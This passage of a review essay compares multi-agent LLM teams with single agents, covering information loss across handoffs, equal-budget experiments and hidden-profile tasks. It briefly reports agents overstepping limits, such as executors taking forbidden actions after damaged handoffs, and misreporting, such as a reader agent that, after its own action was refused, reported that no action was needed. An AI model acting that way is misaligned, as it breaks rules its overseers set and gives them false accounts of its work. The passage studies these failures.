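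The rates are weak evidence of everyday risk. Sun and colleagues deliberately added pressures such as an existing plan or repeated assurances that the risk was low. They also simulated all the handoffs within a single model reply and, by default, instructed the executors not to treat a caveat alone as an obstacle.

### Sudden and gradual losses

In the library chains, most of the loss of detail came in the first 20 steps, so a chain of 100 agents was not much worse than a chain of 20. By step 20 the messages were short and plain, and the model could pass them on nearly intact.

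Repeated translation can replace facts rather than delete them, which is arguably worse because the final text looks complete. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. Factual accuracy gradually declined, even though the task doesn't require shortening the text and an ideal translator would lose almost nothing. For news articles, accuracy fell about five times as steeply through Thai as through French. In one chain, a story about a lorry driver fined because his load fell on a passing car became, by the hundredth round, a story about a small car that received compensation after hitting a rock. Tighter prompts and a suitable temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) reduced the distortion. The main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were small models from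 2024 and 2023, so these rates are probably too pessimistic for current systems.

Stronger models still make errors in long chains of edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4 over up to 20 interactions with a document. Single steps that lowered the document's score by at least 10 points accounted for 80–98% of the total damage. The stronger models made these large errors later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small ones.

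This may be compatible with the gradual decline in the translation chains. If 150 documents each suffer one large error, but at different steps, their average accuracy falls smoothly. Few individual handoffs would then lose an amount close to the average. A large error should also be easier to spot than a slow drift, so occasional checks against the original could be worthwhile.

A false claim that enters a chain won't necessarily reach the end. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim with one of six copies of grok-4.3. About a third of the agents connected to that copy adopted the claim, whether there were two, four or five of them, so the average number of agents adopting it rose from 0.67 with two connections to 1.67 with five. If each agent in a pipeline had the same one-in-three chance of adopting the claim, it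 would get past two agents only one time in nine. But the tasks were self-contained, so the agents could presumably check the claim for themselves, which an agent given only a summary can't do.

### Writing each summary from the record

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated three possible causes of the trouble: a new agent takes over, the message it receives is short, or that message is a summary of another summary. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history in context. For comparison, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

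All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, including gpt-6.1-sol, which is much newer than the models in the MMLU relay. After eight games, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. At least in principle, the 300-character limit left enough room to avoid this loss. For every game, Liu had a note of that length that stated all the rules, and with it the weakest of the six models won 95.8% of the time, up from 0.6% without it.

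When each new agent received the complete record of the earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm. In another version, the next player still got only a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could read the record of every earlier game. On the games where the loss was largest, this recovered 70% to 82% of it, though only the two stronger of the three models regained most of their loss. With gpt-6.1-sol, the notes stated 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries instead of the full record.

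The reason resembles the connector problem. Some rules become visible only by comparing several games, so the writer can't tell from any single game what to keep. The loss was largest in games that a model could learn only after several attempts. There was no loss in games that the model learned within two attempts or never learned. According to Liu, a stronger model therefore moves the loss to harder games without removing it.

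The remedy requires more reading. Over eight games, seven notes reach another player. The writers of those notes read seven game records in total if each reads only its own game, and 28 if each also reads all the earlier ones. In a long investigation this could take a lot of compute, but rereading the earlier records only for every third or fourth note might be a reasonable compromise.

A single agent that keeps a running summary has the same problem. According to *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to write such summaries, a detail left out of the summary is gone unless the agent comes across it again, but nothing relevant is lost if the summary is long enough to hold everything needed for the next update.

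Builders often try to prevent these losses by giving the message a fixed structure. Liu asked the note writers to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but this helped very little. Structure helped much more in the office tasks. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and added four items: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Recognition of the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

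The two results are compatible because structured handoffs seem to preserve findings much better than clues. The reviewer in the office tasks had already reached the right conclusion, so a form with the right fields could pass it to the executor. The players in Liu's games were still working out the rules, and a heading for confirmed rules doesn't help an agent that hasn't found any.

The choice of fields also matters. When Sun and colleagues restored everything except the instruction to stop, only 40.6% of executors recognised the requirement and 7.0% took a forbidden action. When they left out any one of the other three items instead, no executor took a forbidden action. The instruction to stop mattered most for the immediate decision whether to act, but resolving the problem also requires knowing whom to ask.

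A short message can be enough if the receiver can go back to the source. In their November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues dropped the MMLU relay and tested 36 service assignments of the kind already described. Each specialist agent read one record and sent the coordinator one yes/no item. The coordinator could request full records before deciding. The researchers ran each assignment with three sets of reporting instructions, and all 108 decisions were correct. The yes/no messages were far shorter than the prose notes in the MMLU relay, where accuracy collapsed.

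The content of the reports mainly affected how much the coordinator had to reread. In 24 of the assignments, a specialist could report either whether its most likely resource was available or whether any resource was available. The coordinator opened an average of 1.46 records when all specialists reported the first item and 1.58 when all reported the second. A planned mixture of the two reduced the average to 1.00. The paper describes the model only as a language-model coding assistant. The tasks were simple enough for every specialist to report correctly, but harder records might produce errors that no coordinator would think to check.

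A pointer to the source is useful only if the source still exists and someone knows to look there. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the *harness*, the software that runs the agents, can lose evidence even when no model writes a bad summary. It may shorten a tool's result before an agent reads it, stop a worker before it finishes, or drop the older part of a worker's history. A worker may also compute something important that never reaches the agent writing the verdict. What gets cut depends on the harness's rule and how the data is laid out. For instance, if the harness keeps only the first lines of every log, it will always lose an error message on the last line, however many agents read what remains.

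## Experiments that compare one agent with several at equal cost

The chains in the last section show what information a handoff can destroy, but not whether teams are worth building. A fair test of that compares the team with a single agent that has the same tools, files and budget. Both should also get the same help with preparation. If each worker receives only the three files it needs while the single agent receives three hundred, whoever selected those files has already done part of the team's work.

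In some comparisons, the single agents and the teams also work on different tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports an average of 121,000 tokens for single-agent runs and 63,000 for team runs. Most of the single-agent tasks were of one very demanding kind, decision support for work orders, so the gap doesn't show that teams need fewer tokens for the same work.

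Experiments rarely match every resource exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that an unequal comparison can still be informative if it is unequal in the right direction. For tokens, if a team does no better than a single agent that used the same number or fewer, it has no advantage at equal tokens over the best that single agents can do. If a team beats a single agent that used at least as many tokens, it has shown an advantage only over that agent. If a team wins with more tokens or loses with fewer, the comparison doesn't show whether it would have an advantage at equal tokens.

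### Multi-step questions on a fixed thinking budget

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams of agents the same thinking budget. They used questions from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, which require several facts in a row. In a four-hop question, each fact is needed to find the next. They tested two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts contained the question but no documents, so every agent had the same evidence and had to rely on what it had learned in training.

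A single agent could use the whole budget on one line of reasoning, while the five kinds of team had to divide it. In one kind, the pipeline, a planner listed steps, workers carried them out in turn, and a last agent assembled the answer. In the other four, the agents worked on independent subtasks, took on roles such as solver and sceptic, debated in pairs, or answered separately and let a judge choose. The table gives the average accuracy over all four models and both sets of questions.

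| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Pipeline | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Independent subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over the best team was largest at 1,000 tokens, where it was three points, and had almost disappeared by 10,000.

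These budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well short of them. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen as a single agent used about 1,300 and the ensemble about 5,600, and both were right 26.3% of the time. Such ties count against the teams. But a team's win under the same limit doesn't show that it would win at equal cost. The clearest win was for debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, at 47.0% against 41.9% with a limit of 5,000. By Google's count, the debaters used 4,644 thinking tokens and the single agent 1,526. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to compare several interpretations of the question before answering, it used 2,260 tokens and reached 45.5%, so most of the gain didn't require a second agent. (The same instruction gave no consistent benefit with the open models.)

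At 100 tokens, four of the five kinds of team beat the single agent on average. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in any of the systems. Another reason to discount it is that the budget isn't a strict limit for Gemini 2.5. On FRAMES, with a nominal budget of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 tokens and scored 36.8% as a single agent, and used 281 tokens and scored 65.4% as a pipeline. The researchers could cut off the open models' reasoning at the limit, and with those models the pipeline led by only about two points.

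Google's token counts are doubtful. With a nominal budget of 500 tokens, the single agent scored 60.0% using 494 tokens by Google's count, and the pipeline apparently did better with 281. But the pipeline's visible reasoning was longer, at roughly 600 tokens compared with the single agent's 370. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Google's count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was instead much higher than the visible reasoning, at 1,687 thinking tokens compared with about 359. Either figure could be far from the amount of computation the model did.

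The evidence from the open models is therefore more trustworthy. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 34.2% on these models and the best team, which used roles, averaged 30.5%, even though the single agent used fewer tokens. Without a limit, the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored almost the same on MuSiQue as a single agent (49.1%) and as a pipeline (48.9%).

The single agent and the pipeline succeeded on some different questions, which the overall scores don't show. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a pipeline. The pipeline's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent never considered, but it also led the pipeline away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got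 right, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 that only the pipeline got right.

These results are weak evidence about handoffs. Each worker in the pipeline saw the original question, the full plan and all earlier outputs, so little could go missing between agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore classes the pipeline as more thinking rather than more agents. When he leaves it out of his analysis of Tran and Kiela's results, the average difference moves from 0.7 points against teams to 0.2 points in their favour. But that lead depends on the 100-token budget. Over the five larger budgets, debate trailed the single agent by an average of 1.4 points.

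### Corrupting the reasoning

The data processing inequality doesn't imply that a message carries less information than a degraded context, so Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up as a single agent's context got worse. To test this, they had Qwen reason about the MuSiQue questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens, damaged the reasoning, and had the model answer from what was left.

With the reasoning intact, the single agent scored 26.0% and the pipeline 22.9%. When the researchers replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the pipeline led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Blanking out 70% of the words also put the pipeline ahead, by about one point. Deleting words did not clearly put the pipeline ahead, and the single agent stayed ahead when up to 30 irrelevant sentences were added.

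Tran and Kiela conclude that a structured team copes better when misleading text is hard to tell from relevant text. Another possible explanation is that the single agent had gained more accuracy from reasoning, so it could lose more when that reasoning was replaced. Its accuracy rose from 20.0% with a budget of 100 tokens to 27.1% with 10,000, while the pipeline's rose only from 22.0% to 23.1%. With 70% of its reasoning replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with 100 tokens.

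The experiment also damaged only the model's private reasoning. The messages between the pipeline's agents stayed intact, so the pipeline, unlike the single agent, kept a clean record of its intermediate results. In the supplier example, this would be like scrambling the agent's own notes. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the folder itself is too long or too messy.

### Splitting the task and shortening the context

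Replacing a single agent with a team divides the task and also reduces the text each agent sees. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* separates these effects by comparing three systems. A plain single agent works on the task in one context. A *stepwise* single agent follows the same subtasks and role instructions as the team, but keeps everything in one context. The team gives each subtask to a separate worker, which sees only its own instructions and a short message from the previous worker. Comparing the team with the stepwise agent therefore isolates the effect of shortening the context.

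The paper also offers a formula for when this should help. Let $M$ be the full context of one worker, $m$ the message it sends, $X$ the next worker's instructions and $Y$ what that worker has to find out. The formula starts from the *information bottleneck*, an existing theory of compression in which a good message minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = I(M;m) - \beta\, I(m;Y \mid X).$$

The first term charges for every bit of context that the message keeps. The second gives credit for bits that matter to the next worker, and the number $\beta$ sets how much credit. A single agent keeps everything, so for it $m = M$ and the first term is $H(M)$. Subtracting the team's cost from the single agent's gives the gain from the handoff:

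$$G = \underbrace{H(M \mid m)}_{\text{context removed}} - \beta\,\underbrace{\big[I(M;Y \mid X) - I(m;Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{relevant information lost}}.$$

A weak model is easily distracted, so the paper gives it a small $\beta$, which favours short messages. A strong model can pick out the relevant parts of a long context, so its $\beta$ is large and losing information hurts its performance more. The same handoff could therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

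However, nobody measured $\beta$. The paper calls it a qualitative parameter and infers it from the model's general ability. It also uses the structure of each task to judge how much information a short message would lose. The formula therefore can't predict whether a new team will beat a single agent, and once the result is known, one can usually find a $\beta$ that fits.

A deeper problem is that the formula assumes, rather than proves, that fewer bits of context are better. A real model may gain from a shorter context, but the benefit needn't be proportional to the number of bits removed. Removing one misleading sentence could help a model more than removing a long, tidy table that it would have ignored. In the lookup problem, if the manual has 1,024 independent yes/no entries and both agents know which entry matters, an empty message removes 1,024 bits of context and loses one relevant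 bit. The formula counts this as a gain unless $\beta$ is above 1,024, even though the next agent would have to guess. For any $\beta$ up to 1, sending nothing never scores worse than sending everything, whatever the task.

The experiments are more useful than the formula. They cover household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), office software (WorkBench), web research (WideSearch) and trip planning (TravelPlanner). The paper scores trip plans separately for common sense and for hard constraints such as the budget, so there are six measures. Testing three models on each gives 18 comparisons. Each cell below shows the team's lead in percentage points, first over the stepwise agent and then over the plain single agent.

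| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | +19.4 / 0.0 | +15.7 / −1.5 | +2.3 / −6.0 |
| Web research | +7.9 / +11.4 | +6.3 / +14.1 | +2.8 / +2.6 |
| Trips, common sense | +1.1 / +1.1 | +18.3 / +10.0 | +2.8 / +4.4 |
| Shopping | +8.0 / +5.0 | +8.6 / −5.0 | −0.3 / +0.3 |
| Office software | −0.5 / −3.4 | −8.6 / −6.2 | −1.4 / −3.4 |
| Trips, hard constraints | +1.7 / +1.7 | +16.1 / +11.6 | −23.3 / −17.7 |

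The team beat the stepwise agent, the baseline for the paper's conclusions, in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but it beat the plain single agent in only ten. The choice of baseline matters in the household tasks, where the plain agent completed 67.9% with the smallest model. Following the team's two-step plan in one context reduced this to 48.5%, and moving the steps into separate contexts brought it back to 67.9%. The shorter contexts made up for the loss caused by splitting the task, but the result was no better than leaving the task whole.

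Those figures come from runs with worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the smallest model completed 36.6% of household tasks as a plain single agent and 54.5% as a team. So working as a team helped the model when its prompt had no examples, but adding examples helped more and didn't require a second agent.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, found much the same on ALFWorld with another 7-billion-parameter model. They used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, giving both searches the same number of model calls. The improved single agent completed 75.4% of 134 tasks and the team 76.9%, a difference of two tasks. When working on tasks, the team needed 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent. The search improved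 only the executor's instructions and left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. On WebShop, the team scored lower than the single agent, though the gap could be due to chance. This is a small preprint with one model, and a test with 134 tasks could easily miss an advantage of a few percentage points.

### What the messages left out

The office tasks in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* show how a handoff can lose a decision. One task is to check whether visits to a website exceeded a certain level and, if so, to create a job due "next Friday". The date is Thursday 30 November, so the correct deadline is 8 December. In the team, a reader agent can look things up and a writer agent can make changes. With Qwen3.5-27B, the reader took "next Friday" to mean 1 December and put that date in a form. The form had no field for the original phrase, so the writer couldn't notice the mistake. With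 GPT-4o-mini, the reader worked out the right date but tried to create the job itself. When the software refused, the reader reported that no action was needed. With both models, the stepwise agent could still see the request and got the deadline right.

The largest loss in the table, 23.3 points on the hard constraints of trip planning, is partly a result of how the researchers divided the task, because they didn't give any worker the total budget. In one example with a limit of \$1,400, the team using Qwen3.5-27B planned a trip for \$1,599, while the stepwise agent could see the limit and met it. A builder could have avoided this by including the total budget in each worker's instructions. Because the loss depends on that handoff, it doesn't show how teams of strong models perform in general.

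To check that missing information was the cause, the researchers also removed relevant details from messages that had worked. In the household tasks, they deleted the location and state of the object that the next worker needed. Success fell by 1.5 points (two tasks out of 134) with the two weaker models and by 5.2 points with the strongest. Accuracy fell in every comparison the paper reports, as the theory predicts, but most drops were small, perhaps because a worker can find the object again by looking around the house.

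All three systems had the same limit on steps, but their token use could differ. The models, including the one labeled "strong" in the paper, are modest by the standards of late 2026.

### Published designs on a common footing

Known designs are hard to compare because each was published with its own model, tools and scoring. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six of them in a shared framework, BenchAgent, and used GPT-4.1 for all of them. They ran each design three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reading, coding, instruction following and retrieval.

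| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Five of the six teams scored below the single agent, but only the losses by ChatEval and LLM-Debate are informative about equal token use, because those two teams used more tokens than the single agent. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens, so they might have caught up with more. EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent in all three runs but used 27% more tokens, and the single agent might have done as well with that many. Nearly two thirds of EvoAgent's net gain came from one benchmark, a set of varied reasoning puzzles called BBH.

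The framework limits the number of steps in each run of its basic agent, but a team may run that agent several times, so equal step limits don't give equal total budgets. The single agent can also delegate web searches to a helper, so it isn't entirely a one-agent system.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. LLM-Debate gained nearly ten points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and ChatEval gained 22 points on following detailed instructions. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the single agent was right 48.9% of the time and every team did worse, with ChatEval at 4.4%. ChatEval did badly partly because its agents abandoned right answers during discussion. Fu and colleagues compared its first and final answers on 371 school-level arithmetic problems and found that the discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

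The result most favourable to teams comes from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents search the web, read files and use other tools. A team called Jarvis solved 77 of 165 tasks, while the single agent solved 62. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens, so higher token use can't explain its better score. But each system was run only once, and Jarvis was the best of six teams, so luck may explain part of the gap. The systems also chose their own searches and files, so we can't tell from the scores whether Jarvis found better evidence, made better use of the same evidence, or both.

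### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* collects 516 team configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's, and examines what each was compared with. Five of the studies report both a single pass by one agent and a vote over several samples. In these paired comparisons, teams beat the single pass 123 times, but in 53 of those cases they did not beat the vote. Many of those 53 wins over the single pass were within the range of chance, so the drop can't all be attributed to the stronger baseline.

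In the comparisons with a vote or a matched resource, teams trailed by an average of 4.2 points and failed to lead in 74% of cases. In studies that matched a resource, the deficit was 1.2 points. Under the audit's rule, 356 of the 516 configurations failed to beat a single-agent baseline that used no more of the matched resource, 51 beat one that used at least as much, and 109 were undecided.

These averages don't describe the literature as a whole, because six of the nine studies set out to check claims made for teams, and one would expect such studies to find disappointing results. Results also seem to depend on who runs the test. One team method scored 8.9 points above the baselines its inventors chose, but was 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

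Sajjadi Mohammadabadi directly compared debate with voting, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions in the relay experiment. Five copies debated for three rounds, used about 19,600 tokens per question, and were right 56.7% of the time. A vote over 16 independent answers used about 14,000 tokens and was right 58.1% of the time. Given the margin of error, debate could be anywhere from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, so the test rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a second design, one agent wrote the final answer after reading several others' attempts. This design scored 7.2 points lower than votes using the same number of tokens, a bigger gap than chance would explain. The model has no separate thinking mode, so the experiment couldn't compare debate with one long chain of reasoning.

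The audit also takes 18 comparisons on software tasks from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a large study by Yubin Kim and colleagues. The study limits single agents and centrally controlled teams to the same number of iterations. The teams were ahead in five of the 18 comparisons and trailed by 4.2 points on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that, in this study, the benefit of a team on tasks with tools levels off once a single agent reaches about 45% accuracy.

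### Where teams win and lose

One reason for such a threshold is that a team has little room to improve on a strong single agent and much more room to do worse. With worked examples, a single Qwen3.5-27B agent completed 99.3% of household tasks, so a team could gain at most 0.7 percentage points. Across the six measures in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, the team led the plain single agent by about three points with the smallest model and four with GPT-4o-mini, but trailed by three with Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model. Most of that deficit comes from the withheld trip budget. Excluding that effect, Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well either way.

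A team does not always help a weak model. In the trip-planning experiment, the smallest model planned almost no acceptable trips under any arrangement. GPT-4o-mini benefited most, because it could do each part but tended to leave gaps in the whole. In one example, its stepwise agent left two nights without accommodation, while the team's separate accommodation worker filled them in. Dylan and colleagues' model was also small, and a team gave it no measurable advantage.

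The evidence that teams help with long or noisy contexts is indirect. The team's lead over the stepwise agent shows that removing earlier text can help a weak model, and the test with corrupted reasoning shows that a pipeline can outperform a single agent whose notes are mostly nonsense. But neither experiment compares a team with a well-prompted single agent at equal tokens as the documents get longer. The plain single agent often matched or beat the team when it had the same long history as the stepwise agent. A long context therefore seems to do most harm when the agent must also follow a plan or role that doesn't suit it.

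A clearer factor is whether the parts of a task depend on one another. The four-hop questions have to be worked through in order, because an agent needs the first fact to look up the second. On these questions, Tran and Kiela's team of agents designed for independent subtasks scored lower than the single agent at every budget above 100 tokens. Every team also lost to the single agent on the competition mathematics problems, which tend to need one continuous argument. In the office tasks, the second agent needed exact details from the first, and the team lost with all three models.

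Web research is the opposite case. A WideSearch task might be to list the products of six drinks brands, with each of three workers covering two brands. No worker needs the others' results, so there are no handoffs, and a program joins the three tables. The team beat both the plain and the stepwise single agent with every model. Some of its lead over the plain agent may come from GPT-5, which the researchers used to divide each task in advance for the team but not for the plain agent. The stepwise agent had the same division and still scored 2.8 to 7.9 points below the team. All the systems searched the live web, so the workers may also have found pages that the single agents missed.

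Even this advantage depends on the scoring method. With Qwen3.5-27B, the team got more individual entries right than the plain single agent, but it completed none of the 66 tables without error, while the plain agent completed three. The team's tables would be better for a company that wants as many leads as possible, but not for one that needs a complete and correct list before it can act.

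## Experiments that divide the evidence among agents

The agents in the equal-cost comparisons mostly worked from the same evidence. When the evidence is divided, a message can also give the deciding agent new information, although in practice much of that information never reaches the decision.

### Facts that nobody mentions

The problem is familiar from research on people. In a *hidden-profile* task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus developed in 1985, the facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option. Each member also knows facts that nobody else does, and these reveal the right option when combined. Human groups often miss it because they spend more of their discussion on the facts they share.

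Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of such tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has offered shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the water is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a road. Like the connector types in the earlier example, these facts are complements, since the high river rules out the bridge only when combined with the news about the dam.

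The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. They kept the 57 in which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's share. They then added three tasks of their own and five from studies of people, for a total of 65.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, while teams with the facts divided among their members were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Before discussion, the agents were right between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model, so discussion helped but left most of the gap. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did better alone weren't reliably better in a team. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

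People also struggled when Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to groups of four. They were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap between partial and full information for people, and less than a third of it for the model.

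HiddenBench is deliberately hard, because the shared facts always favor the wrong answer. In ordinary work, they presumably favor the right answer more often than not. The agents also didn't know that their facts differed, which a sensible builder would tell them. The results are therefore useful mainly for showing how discussion can fail, and are weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Getting the facts out

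A team could fail because its members don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues included all of each agent's facts in its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Without this change, the weaker models tended to agree on a popular option before the decisive facts came up. This resembles the false consensus described earlier, except that here further discussion could have brought out the missing facts.

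Asking the agents to share was less effective. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, so an agent told to share everything may have had to leave some information out.

Agents were more accurate when they followed a fixed procedure. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% with the smaller Flash-Lite.

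The size of these gains is uncertain because the baseline scores are strangely low. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on the 18 tasks but 55.0% on all 65, and Flash-Lite scored 4.3% and 39.4%. A random choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such large differences. Even compared with the 65-task scores, the procedure would have gained about 18 points with Flash and 35 with Flash-Lite.

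Instructing one of four agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dissent seems to help a team that agrees too early and disrupt one that was already sharing its facts.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. The improvement was 35 points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven. The trend is rough, because each of the larger sizes had only five tasks and groups of six did better than groups of five. Some decline is likely, though, because the instructions for writing the tasks required every hidden fact to matter. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of being mentioned, all would be mentioned 51% of the time in a group of three and 21% of the time in a group of seven.

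### Format, selection and use

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* uses tasks with known probabilities, so it can measure exactly how much each message was worth, which HiddenBench doesn't do. The study mainly tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with some checks on Google's Gemma-4-E4B. When agents sent facts, they chose which ones and a program copied them out, so they could omit a fact but not misstate it. This makes it possible to tell whether the message format, the sender or the reader caused an error.

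One task is a harder version of the connector example. The order specifies a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the delivered product must match the connector and meet the other two requirements. The team was right in 44 of 60 cases when the agents reported probabilities and the pooling formula combined them, and in all 60 when a fixed rule sent the underlying facts to a final reader. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better reasoning by the senders couldn't have improved the first result.

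The team with probability reports scored 44 out of 60, or 73%. Always answering "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible pairs of order and product are compatible. The reports therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of yes/no answers, although they did make the team's probability estimates somewhat more accurate.

By contrast, in the task with three machine monitors, where the private readings were independent given the truth, the pooling formula gave the correct posterior for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models. Another task tested the theory between these extremes. Two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code, and whether the two bits matched gave an extra clue. Across nine settings, the theoretical loss from sending only probabilities ranged from zero to one bit. With the larger Qwen model, the measured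 loss was always within 0.03 bits of the theoretical loss.

The theory was much less predictive with the smaller model. In three of the settings, the measured loss rose as the theoretical loss fell, because the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated and it made mistakes even when it was given all the facts.

The lookup problem tests selection. The manual had 16 or 64 entries, and the two agents' messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the question spoke first, both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases. When the manual's contents had to be sent without knowledge of the question, a fixed rule that sent the first seven entries produced 74 right answers. The needed entry was among those seven in only 29 cases, so many of the right answers were lucky guesses.

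Results were worse when the models chose the entries, with 66 right answers for the smaller model and 69 for the larger one. Neither could predict which entry would matter, and both sent fewer entries than would have fitted. When every agent had the question from the start, both ways of communicating led to 100 right answers out of 100. The difficulty was therefore in choosing what to send, as the bounds on the lookup problem suggest.

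Writing the message more compactly, as hexadecimal digits, removed the difficulty. Even the 64-entry manual then fitted within the limit, and the larger Qwen model answered correctly in all 50 cases tested without any agent asking a question first.

Asking first works only if the agent that knows the question sends it, and the Gemma agent failed to do so in 32 of 50 exchanges. Its team answered correctly in 35 cases, compared with 37 when the fixed rule sent entries without a question. In all 16 cases where both the question and the relevant entry arrived, the final answer was right. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally failed to send the question, which led to 18 errors. In 17 of them, the reader reported complete certainty, although an ideal reader would have reported about 50%.

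There was another avoidable loss in the task with orders and products. The larger Qwen model was right in all 60 cases when the agents chose their facts independently, but in only 53 when they spoke in turn. The researchers gave the first speaker a smaller share of the token limit and advised it to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant ones and all three would have fitted. The temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 discussions. The same model answered every failed case correctly when it had the complete facts, so the loss came from how the researchers allocated space and doesn't show that discussion itself hurts.

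A reader can also fail to use facts it has received. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the whole table fitted into a message of about 240 tokens. The larger Qwen model received the full table and the question, and answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. When the researchers raised its thinking budget from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and left the prompts unchanged, it answered all 25 correctly. The difference is only three cases, but its cause is unusually clear, because the evidence and therefore the Bayes risk stayed the same and only the shortfall changed.

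Asking first also gave 25 right answers out of 25, with only 28 tokens of messages. But it used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, compared with 5,100 for reading the whole table with the smaller thinking budget, because three agents reasoned instead of one.

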